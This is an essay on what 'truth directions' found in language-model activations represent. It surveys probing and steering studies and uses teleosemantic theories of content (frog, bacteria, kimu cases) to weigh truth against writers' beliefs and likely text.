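# What truth directions in language models represent: truth, writers' beliefs or likely text

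## Truth directions and the idea that function fixes content

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In many models, these numbers differ consistently between true and false sentences. When researchers plot the activations as points in a space, those for true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", lie towards one end of a particular line, and those for false statements lie towards the other. They call this line a truth direction.

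What a truth direction represents is in dispute. The model learned from text, which records what people believed and chose to write, and that is often but not always true. The direction might represent that a statement is true, that the people who write about such matters believe it, or that it is likely text. "Paris is in France" fits all three descriptions, so statements like it can't show which one the direction represents. Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, offers one way to choose. On these theories, the content of an internal state, meaning what it represents, depends on the function for which selection or learning kept it.

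### Tokens, activations and the next-token objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, given the prompt "The cat sat on the", the model assigns some probability to each of "mat", "banana" and "aardvark" (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

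The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that at this stage carries information about that token alone. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a small neural network transforms the result. By the later layers, the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. These intermediate vectors are the activations, and they exist only while the model is processing a given text. The weights, which determine what each layer does to its input, are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards.

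Training sets the weights. The developers feed the model a text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights by gradient descent, which calculates for every weight the small change that would have improved the prediction. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises the loss

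L = − Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position in every training text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. This is the next-token objective. Truth appears nowhere in it: predicting a false sentence well lowers the loss just as much as predicting a true one. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. Whatever pressure there is has to come indirectly, from the help that such a representation gives in predicting text.

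### How researchers find a truth direction

The search starts from a set of statements whose truth values are known. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, run each statement through a model and record the activation at one layer over the final full stop, the position that has had access to the entire sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, each such activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After subtracting the average activation, they fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations:

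p(true) = σ(w · h).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of 4,096 coefficients, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Logistic regression finds the w that makes the known labels most probable, and this w is the truth direction at that layer. Because the probe only adds up the coordinates with fixed coefficients, it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

Researchers discovered truth directions in about 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues separated true from false statements without using labels and other groups did so with labelled examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced a simpler method, which subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark also showed that the separation was linear in the larger LLaMA-2 models and carried over between unrelated subjects.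 Probes they fitted to number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

By itself, a successful probe establishes only a correlation, which other properties that accompany truth in the fitted statements could also produce. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to plain statements about cities, and these sort other plain statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Up to about the tenth layer, however, the same probes get negated statements backwards, so that "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is classified as false. The direction in these early layers must be tracking something other than truth, perhaps how closely a city and a country are associated. The problem disappears in the middle layers. Probes can also fail when the subject or the task changes. Liu,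 Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fitted a probe to a single benchmark and saw its accuracy fall by about 25 points on other datasets. Fitting to more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to around 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

A probe may also pick up information that the model carries but never uses. Steering tests for this by adding the direction to the model's activations and measuring how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a 13-billion-parameter model statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and added a direction fitted to statements about cities. For false statements, the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved 85% of the way to its usual level for true ones. Subtracting the direction for true statements moved the preference 97% of the way to its usual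 level for false ones. That direction clearly has a causal role, but others seem not to have the expected one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extracted a general direction that sorted statements well across many domains, yet steering with it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers. Most of their domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it.

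Even a direction that passes both tests could represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed".

### Content, error and function

A state with content can be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. A belief that today is hot could be false on the same sunny day. Specifying a state's content therefore means saying when the state is correct and when it is in error. Correlation alone doesn't determine this, since smoke usually occurs with fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not a mistake about anything.

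Teleosemantics uses functions to define when a representation is correct. A function, in this sense, is an effect that explains why selection kept something. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. On the simplest version of the theory, a state represents the condition it has the function of corresponding to, and it is in error when it occurs without that condition. Ruth Millikan's influential version adds a producer, the mechanism that generates the representation, and a consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. For example, a frog's visual system produces signals that trigger a snap of the tongue. The representation's content is the condition that normally had to hold for the consumer's response to have the effects that explain why selection kept the consumer. In a language model,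 the obvious candidates are the earlier layers as the producer, since they compute the activation, and the later layers as the consumer, since they turn it into predictions.

### Why training counts as selection

A language model has no ancestors, so its states cannot get their functions from natural selection, but many teleosemantic theories don't require that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau appeals to learning, Fred Dretske appeals to conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that selection needs only differential retention, in which some things persist and others do not, even if nothing reproduces.

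Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training fits this pattern. Training tends to preserve weight settings that lower the loss and alter those that raise it. Suppose that, early in training, some weights happen to make the activation at the end of a sentence differ a little between true and false statements, and later layers use this difference to predict the next words slightly better. Gradient descent will then tend to strengthen both the difference and its use. By the end of training, the difference exists because it improved prediction, much as hearts exist because they pump blood.

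Goldstein and Levinstein see the main disanalogy between natural selection and gradient descent as the fact that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, and the definition of a function supports them, since it depends on why a trait persisted and not on how it first arose. A difference that is harder to dismiss is that natural selection works on a population of rivals, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single model. Garson's notion of retention seems broad enough to cover this, but someone who insists on competition between variants would have reason to deny that trained weights have functions at all.

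Training shapes a model's weights, but a truth direction is a direction in its activations, and many activations arise from sentences that never occurred in the training text. On Millikan's theory, a new item can still derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. An activation for a new sentence would then have a function because the weights that generate it do.

### One activation, several verdicts

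A model could be trained only on text written before 1980, and models with earlier cutoffs already exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text written before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents one trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult (Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936), but such models do assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs.

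The imagined model's training text contains many medical claims that have since turned out to be mistaken. In 1982, according to the Nobel Assembly (2005), the medical profession still considered stress and lifestyle the major causes of peptic ulcers. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, whose discovery won Barry Marshall and Robin Warren the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine, causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of stomach ulcers. Stress may still contribute. In *Perceived stress as a risk factor for peptic ulcers*, a Danish survey of 17,525 people, Deding, Ejlskov and colleagues (2016) found that the most stressed fifth had about twice the risk of the least stressed. "Stress causes ulcers" here means that stress is the main cause, which is false.

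Suppose the model processes "stress causes ulcers" and the activation falls on the true side of the truth direction. If the content of that state is that the statement is true, the state is wrong. If the content is that people who write about the subject believe the statement, the state is correct, because doctors did believe it. The state is also correct if its content is that the statement is likely text, because medical books of the period contained many such sentences. The activation and its effects on the model's output are the same on every reading. The readings differ only on whether the state is mistaken, and measuring this one activation more closely would not show which of them is right.

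The ulcer example doesn't separate belief from likely text, but the two can differ. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models can write like people of a given period, cautions that modelling texts may not yield a model of the minds that wrote them. People believe many things they never write down, such as that a piano weighs more than a teaspoon. They also write things they don't believe. "In those days animals could talk" is a likely sentence near the start of a fairy tale, but nobody believes it. The table gives the verdicts, assuming that the activation falls on the true side for all of these statements.

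| Statement | Content is truth | Content is writers' belief | Content is "this is probable text" | Content is "agreeing text is likely to follow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stress causes ulcers" (text from before 1980) | Error | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "A piano weighs more than a teaspoon" | Correct | Correct | Error | Correct |
| "In those days animals could talk" (in a fairy tale) | Error | Error | Correct | Correct |

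The verdicts on the fairy tale are based on reading the sentence as a claim about the actual past. Read as a claim about the story, it is true and readers believe it. Probes may well classify the sentence according to this second reading. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and their probes fitted to ordinary facts classified fictional statements well.

The last two columns of the table are both versions of likely text, and they are easy to confuse. In one, the state represents that the statement was probable given the text before it. In the other, it represents that the text after the statement will probably agree with it. Hardly any text contains the sentence about the piano, but one that did would almost certainly continue as though pianos were heavier. The reverse is true in a list of popular misconceptions, where "the Great Wall of China is visible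 from the Moon" is quite a likely entry but is followed by a denial.

The version about agreement is closer to the next-token objective, because researchers usually read the activation at the end of the statement, when the model has only later text left to predict. It is also harder to rule out. Experimenters can control for a statement's probability by including true statements that are unlikely as text, but factual writing that states something its author believes will nearly always go on to agree with it.

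## Why a function can leave content open

In the ulcer example, a single activation had several possible contents, and whether the state was mistaken depended on which one it had. Teleosemantics is supposed to choose between them by the state's function. Philosophers first tried this on animals, and it proved hard even for frogs and bacteria, because most mechanisms do several useful things at once. We can therefore describe a mechanism's function in several ways, and each description gives its signals a different content.

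The difficulty grew out of an older one, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. On the crudest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause a certain thought of Joan's, but one evening a small fox causes it. Joan has surely mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this theory the thought means "a cat or a small fox", because both cause it, so Joan has made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any candidate error on this theory becomes a correct representation as soon as it happens.

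Functions seem to solve the disjunction problem, since a fox can cause Joan's thought without the thought having the function of corresponding to foxes. Fodor disagreed, writing in 1990 that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Shapiro quotes this remark in *Darwin and Disjunction* to dispute it.

### The frog and properties that occur together

A frog feeds itself by snapping at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. Fodor assumed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are then the same behavior, with the same benefit to the frog. The frog's detector could be described as having the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things, and Fodor argued that the history of selection gives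 no reason to prefer either description.

The choice determines whether the frog makes a mistake when it responds to a pellet rolled past it. The frog is mistaken if the signal means "fly", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though it gets no food.

This is close to the disjunction problem, because "small, dark, moving thing" covers both flies and pellets. Fodor sometimes stated the rival content as a disjunction, "fly or pellet". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks this version asks too much of teleosemantics. No pellets existed in the environment where selection took place, so "fly or pellet" has no better claim to be the content than "fly or flying pig". Explaining why such gerrymandered properties don't count is a general problem in philosophy, and no theory of content should have to solve it alone. Even without the disjunction, two ordinary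 properties remain, being a fly and being small, dark and moving, and nothing settles which of them is the content.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always make a thumping noise when they pump blood, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. Fodor raised examples of properties that are harder to separate, such as having a heart and having a kidney, or being three-sided and being three-angled. Karen Neander answered in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a mechanism can respond to one property and not the other if the two differ in what they can cause. Otherwise, there may be only one property with two names.

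Fodor later attacked the broader idea that natural selection can favour a trait *for* one thing rather than another. In *Against Darwinism*, he argues that a mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even where all and only such nuisances are flies. *Darwin and Disjunction* had already answered his earlier argument about the frog by maintaining that biologists cannot do without such distinctions, because a representation counts as the solution to a problem the animal faced only under some descriptions. The theory of how animals forage, for example, depends on choosing the right descriptions.

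Even if Fodor is wrong about selection in general, the frog remains a hard case, because its prey's appearance and its prey's nutritional value both helped to cause the frog to be fed. The frog caught food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and what it swallowed fed it because it was nutritious. The prey's appearance therefore differs from the thumping of the heart, which only accompanies the pumping.

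Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows with some simple algebra why the benefits of a detector cannot settle the matter. Suppose that the detector is either on or off, and let F be a candidate for what it detects. The contribution of detecting F to the animal's fitness is

C(F) = P(F) · [P(on | F) · w(on | F) + P(off | F) · w(off | F)] + P(not F) · [P(on | not F) · w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) · w(off | not F)],

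where each w is the average value to the animal of one kind of outcome: a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. Martínez applies this to an imaginary creature that eats round orange things, most of which are peaches, but it works equally well for the frog. Imagine that 100 small, dark things move past a frog, 90 of them flies and 10 of them pellets, and that the frog snaps at them all. Each fly is worth 5 units of fitness, each pellet costs 1, and nothing else matters. If the detector is for flies, it has scored 90 hits worth 450 units and 10 false alarms that cost 10, which makes 440. If it is for small, dark, moving things, it has scored 100 hits and no false alarms, and the average hit is worth 4.4 units, which again makes 440. The two descriptions sort the same snaps under different headings, so the total cannot change. The example also drops Fodor's assumption that the two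 properties always occur together, and the difficulty survives.

### The bacteria and remote conditions

Fred Dretske's 1986 case concerns how far away the represented condition lies. Some ocean bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, and swimming along them leads the bacteria towards the mud, as *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (Scientific American, 1981) explains. The mud contains relatively little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards instead, to their death.

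Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be one. Whether it is depends on the magnetosomes' function. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bar magnet has caused an error. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly and the bacteria were unlucky.

Selection does not easily distinguish between these functions, because the bacteria can detect the oxygen-free mud only by detecting the field. Any selection for indicating the mud was also selection for indicating the field. This is the problem of distal content, and it arises for people too. A person who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, but detects it only through the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on the retina. A theory of content has to explain why the visual state represents the chair and not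 the light or the retinal pattern.

Artiga calls this horizontal indeterminacy because the candidates lie at different points along a causal path. In the frog example, the indeterminacy is vertical because the signal could represent different properties of the same object.

The disjunction problem reappears if we try to fix the case by giving the bacteria a second sense. Suppose they could also detect the mud by its dim light. Their internal state could no longer plausibly represent the magnetic field alone, since dim light would produce the same state. But it could still represent "magnetic north lies this way or the light is dim" rather than "there is little oxygen this way". Dretske saw that adding more senses would only make the disjunction longer.

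### The antelope and chains of benefits

Neander's example from 1995 is about functions in general, and only indirectly about representation. In a population of antelopes, selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture in summer. They become better nourished, more resistant to disease, quicker to escape predators and more attractive to mates, so more of them survive and reproduce.

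Everything on this list was useful and helped cause the selection of the new haemoglobin. It would be arbitrary to say that the haemoglobin is only for the uptake of oxygen, or only for the pasture.

The same is true of the frog's detector. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and catching them provided nutrients that helped it survive. Selection favoured the detector for this whole sequence. The prey's appearance and its food value matter at different stages, and neither is a by-product of the other. The two need not always occur together, so the problem would remain even if many dark specks were inedible and much of the frog's food were pale.

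Disjunction matters less in this case than in the other two. Nobody wants to say that the haemoglobin has the function of increasing oxygen uptake *or* improving the diet, because it improved the diet by increasing oxygen uptake. Nicholas Agar's proposal uses a conjunction instead. On his view, the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving frog food, which includes every property that played a causal role. Artiga objects that such a list has no natural end. It would also have to include being free of poison and good for the frog's fitness, and the result would look nothing like the contents that biologists or anyone else ascribe to animals.

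### Dependence between causes and open-ended learning

Apart from the philosophers who accept that some animal signals have no single content, most people in this debate have tried to add something to the bare idea of a function. Fodor took a different course and tried to do without functions altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out his theory, which he called asymmetric dependence, in terms of causal laws. A state R means X if it meets these conditions:

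- It is a law that Xs cause R.
- Anything else that causes R does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not cause R only because the other thing does.
- This dependence holds at the present time, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

Foxes, for example, cause thoughts of dogs only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause them if foxes did not. The condition about time excludes cases of conditioning. A bell may make a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food.

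If all flies turned white, they would no longer set off the frog's signal, but other small, dark, moving things still would. If the frog changed so that small, dark, moving things no longer set off the signal, flies wouldn't set it off either. The flies' power to cause the signal therefore depends on the power of small, dark, moving things to cause it, and not the other way round. On this theory, the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a pellet is not in error.

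But the same test can be repeated one step nearer to the frog's brain. Suppose light changed so that small, dark, moving things cast a new kind of image on the retina. They would no longer set off the signal, but the old kind of image still would. By Fodor's test, the signal now seems to mean a pattern on the retina. In practice, many different images set it off, and none is more basic than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in this case no law is fundamental, so the theory assigns no meaning.

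Dretske's solution relies on the variety of nearer causes. He conceded that the actual bacteria, with their one magnetic sense, have no clear capacity for error. But bacteria that could learn might start with the magnetic field, then come to use dim light as a sign of the mud, then some chemical in the water, with no limit to the signs they could add. At any moment one could list the stimuli that produce the internal state, but the list would soon be out of date. Only the lack of oxygen would stay the same. Dretske argued that if the state has a lasting content, it must be the lack of oxygen.

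Garson gives a more realistic example in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. A kangaroo rat that can already recognise rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to recognise them by smell too, and the state that all these stimuli produce is about the snake.

Barry Loewer objected that learning ends when the animal dies. The list of stimuli is then complete, and one could say that the state had the function of indicating whatever was on it. Garson thinks that a more careful description of the function avoids this objection. The function of the rat's learning mechanism is to produce the state in response to whatever stimuli learning happens to recruit, not in response to a particular list, even at a single time. That seems a good answer for animals that learn in this way. It doesn't help with innate perception, which would have no definite content on Dretske's 1986 account. Dretske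 later seems to have dropped the learning requirement.

### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan approaches the problem from the other end, by looking at how the animal uses the signal. Her theory, already met in outline, gives a procedure:

1. Identify the consumer, which in the frog is the set of motor mechanisms that catch prey.
2. Find the consumer's function. The prey-catching mechanisms survived because they fed frogs.
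3. Look back at the occasions when ancestral mechanisms of this kind performed that function in the usual way, the way that explains why selection kept them. Millikan calls this the Normal way, with a capital letter to show that it need not be the most frequent.
4. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the mechanisms to succeed.

The answer to the last question is frog food. Snapping at a pellet never fed any frog, so a signal caused by a pellet is an error. Success also required conditions such as gravity and oxygen, but several interpreters leave these out of the content because they hold whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan treats the bacteria in the same way. The mechanisms that use the magnetosomes gain nothing from pointing north as such, and they do their job only if the magnetosomes point towards water with less oxygen. The bar magnet therefore causes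 a genuine error. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), reasons similarly about the alarm calls of monkeys. A call's content is the circumstance in which the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it would help them to survive.

This seems to solve the problem of distal content, since the frog gets food from the fly and not from the image on its retina. Artiga has a good answer to the objection that light from the fly was just as necessary for success as the fly, because a frog cannot catch what it cannot see. The answer is to take the presence of the signal for granted and ask what else explained the consumer's success. Light mattered only because it helped to produce the signal, so it is excluded from the content, while the presence of a fly to eat still matters.

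Millikan's condition does less well with the chains of benefits that Neander described. A snap benefited the frog only if the fly was nutritious and free of infection and no crow was standing nearby. Taken literally, the condition seems to include all of this in the content. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing signals that correspond to their absence. Artiga still finds too many properties in the content, since being small, nutritious and not poisonous all help to explain why the prey-catching mechanisms succeeded.

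### What the producer responds to

Neander herself looked to the producer of a representation. On her view, sensory systems have response functions, meaning that selection favoured them for going into certain states in response to certain causes. A state R represents C, and not some nearer cause of R, if two conditions hold. First, selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C. Second, if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to a nearer cause, responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

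The requirement that C be a cause narrows down which of a fly's properties the frog's signal can represent. The frog's visual system can be sensitive to size, darkness and movement, because these affect the light that reaches the eye. It is not sensitive to food value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The signal therefore means roughly "something small, dark and moving". The food value of flies helps to explain why the response was useful, but the signal does not represent it.

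The clause about means rules out images on the retina as the content. Selection favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to images of a certain kind, but responding to those images was a means of responding to the things that cast them. Nobody would say that the frog responds to the things as a means of responding to its own retina.

On this theory, a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly, which some philosophers find hard to accept. The theory still allows for errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

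Peter Schulte found a more awkward consequence of Neander's clause. The clause keeps a signal from representing the stimulation of the retina, but it can also make the signal represent something too remote. Suppose that a certain insect turns red when it eats potassium, and that toads evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. Selection then favoured responding to the redness as a means of responding to the potassium. The clause therefore implies that the toad's signal represents potassium, although Neander wanted perception to represent the visible surfaces of things.

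Schulte's own theory keeps Neander's response functions but replaces her clause about means with an appeal to constancy mechanisms, which produce the same state despite large changes in the stimulus. A tennis ball flying towards someone seems to stay the same size, although its image on the retina grows rapidly. Similarly, toads have midbrain cells that respond to worms even though the retinal patterns vary greatly with the circumstances. The cells can therefore have the function of responding to the worm, but not to any single retinal pattern.

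The content could still be a long disjunction of retinal patterns, so Schulte adds that it is the "most natural (least disjunctive)" of the normal causes. If several causes still qualify, as with redness and potassium, he chooses the one nearest to the animal.

Garson's main objection is that Schulte has rediscovered a special case of Dretske's idea. Both theories rely on a mechanism that turns many different stimuli into one internal state. Schulte requires a constancy mechanism, which does this within a single sense, such as vision. But Dretske's argument applies equally well to an animal that combines sight and hearing, and Schulte gives no reason for the narrower condition. Schulte could say that he only set out to explain sensory perception. Garson also considers the rule against disjunctions ad hoc, and he seems to have the stronger case on this point. The rule gives the right result,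 but Schulte simply adds it, whereas Dretske gets the same result from a fact about how some animals learn.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows more things to determine content. It starts with an outcome, such as a frog getting fed, that the system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised that outcome. The system must also produce it through internal states that stand in what Shea calls exploitable relations to the world. One such relation is correlation. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among the internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances between places.

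In the frog, the signal correlates with food, and the mechanisms that aim the tongue exploit that correlation to feed the animal. Shea's account doesn't require dividing the system into a producer and a consumer, so it suits systems whose parts are highly interconnected. But success in feeding again does much to determine the content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Shea's account may share Millikan's problem of overly specific contents.

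### How the language model's case differs

Truth, writers' beliefs and likely text usually go together, much as flies and dark specks do, so one might expect the same theories to carry over with only the names changed. The causal structure is different, however. In the frog's case a single object both causes the signal and satisfies the need that the signal serves:

```
fly --> light --> retinal image --> signal --> snap --> frog eats the fly
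```

In a language model, the thing that causes the activation and the thing that decides whether the prediction succeeds lie on separate branches:

```
fact --> writer's beliefs --> text in the context window --> activation --> prediction
                |
                +--> next token
```

The context window is the text that the model uses to make a prediction. Suppose it contains a sentence from a guidebook, "Paris is in France." The fact that Paris is in France led the writer to believe it, through maps, schooling and perhaps a visit, and this belief led the writer to write the sentence. When the model processes the sentence, it produces an activation at the full stop, and later layers turn this activation into a prediction. The writer's belief also influenced what the writer wrote next, perhaps a remark about other French cities. Training scores the prediction against the token that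 the writer wrote next.

The diagram leaves some things out. Authors consider what they have just written, so the text in the context window also affects the next token directly. Novelists write sentences they don't believe, and some text records facts that nobody has formed a belief about, such as an automatic weather station's temperature log. When a finished model generates text, its own predictions supply the next tokens. But during pretraining the next token is already in the text, and for ordinary factual prose the diagram shows the main connections.

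Success also differs between the two diagrams. A frog's snap succeeds by catching the fly that caused the signal. A prediction doesn't change the training text, and succeeds by giving high probability to a token already there. Neither the token nor the activation caused the other. They tend to agree because the writer's belief helped cause both. On this diagram, the fact influences the next token only through that belief.

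The bacteria come closer to this than the frog does. The earth's magnetic field turns their magnetosomes, not the lack of oxygen in the mud, and the bacteria benefit because the field happens to slope towards the mud. Paul Pietroski invented a purer case, creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for this reason alone.

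Millikan and Neander agree that the frog's signal concerns the thing in front of the frog, and disagree only about which of that thing's properties it represents. In the kimu's case, they also disagree about what the state concerns. Millikan accepts that it represents something like "fewer snorf this way", because the kimu needed the absence of snorf. On Neander's theory it represents red, because red causes it. Pietroski thinks the kimu's behaviour supports the view that it represents red, since kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

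The kimu, like the bacteria, benefit because of an accident of geography. In a language model, a common cause connects the activation with the token that decides success, and this affects which theories can describe the connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's notion of indication allows a sign and what it indicates to have a common cause, and Martínez's definition explicitly allows a third event to cause both. Neander's response functions concern only what causes a state, so applying her theory to a truth direction would mean tracing the activation back through the text to the writer's belief and the fact behind it. Millikan's theory would start with what the later layers need in order to predict a token that had no influence on the activation.

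## The case that the direction represents truth

The simplest answer is that a truth direction represents truth. If so, the model trained on text from before 1980 is wrong about ulcers, regardless of what doctors believed at the time. The philosophers whose arguments support this answer were mostly defending the broader claim that states inside a language model can represent the world and not just text.

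### Tracking truth in order to predict text

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. They compare training with evolution, which favours whatever spreads an organism's genes and doesn't reward true beliefs for their own sake. People still track the truth in some domains, some of the time, presumably because being right about things like where to find water helped their ancestors. A model could likewise track truth because this helps it predict text.

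The pair had already made this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which also showed that two early methods of reading beliefs off a model's activations failed in very basic ways. The comparison with evolution removes a reason for thinking that models cannot track truth, but it doesn't show that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein call that only a "live hypothesis", and in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the earlier paper, they say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

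Goldstein and Levinstein, who count training as a form of selection, make the same point with an example. A model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would do better with some internal grasp of physics. Take the sentence "The force needed to accelerate a 7-kilogram mass at 13 metres per second squared is". A model that has only stored phrases can complete it only if those numbers occurred in its training text, but a model that has learned to multiply mass by acceleration can complete it whatever the numbers are. Training on prediction would then select for the ability to track features of the world.

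In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give a different reason for distinguishing what a model does from what its developers first trained it to do. They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, so describing them as token predictors can't explain why the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Explaining this requires looking at what each has learned about how its tokens are connected.

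Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing can gain a new function if people use it in a new way and its makers then optimise it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. New use alone isn't enough. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have altered the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, since developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

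If this is right, a truth direction has the function of tracking truth only if some stage of training kept or altered it for that purpose. It isn't enough that people ask chatbots factual questions. Grzankowski and colleagues don't say whether any stage of training does this, and they set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning at all.

### Two conditions for representing the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, develop the most detailed version of the case. In the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they hold that an internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions:

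- The state carries information about that thing, through causal connections that may be long and indirect.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

Some neurons in the visual system show how the conditions work together. They respond to edges in a scene, so their activity carries information about edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges is useful. When they respond to the illusory edges of a figure called Kanizsa's triangle, they misrepresent the scene.

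The first condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet. People write about a world they see and act in, so patterns in their text carry information about that world, and a model's activations can carry it too. The second condition is harder to meet because the model's immediate function is to predict tokens, and whether a prediction is correct depends on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can also have "ultimate functions", which it performs by predicting tokens and whose success depends on the world.

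They are most confident about models that have been trained further for accuracy. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the facts because they help to produce preferred answers. These states therefore have the function of carrying that information, even in a model that still makes mistakes. The example assumes that the judges are right, but real judges prefer the answers they believe to be accurate, so the training may partly select for agreement with the judges.

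The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if further training, a relatively marginal procedure, decided whether a model's states are about anything, when models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that states can have content without the system being impressive, as they do in many simple organisms. They also accept the surprising consequence that two models with identical weights could differ in content. If one model had the further training and the other reached the same weights by coincidence through next-token training alone, any states that owe their content to the further training in the first model would lack that content in the second. A truth direction could then represent truth in only one of the models, although measuring their activations would reveal no difference.

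### What prediction alone might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token training is sometimes enough by itself. There are far more ways of describing the world than states of the world. Imagine a thousand facts, each of which people can express in the same thousand ways. A model could store all million sentences, or it could store only two thousand items, the facts and the ways of expressing them. A model with limited capacity will predict better if it stores the facts and the ways of expressing them separately, so training should favour internal states that track whatever lies behind the sentences.
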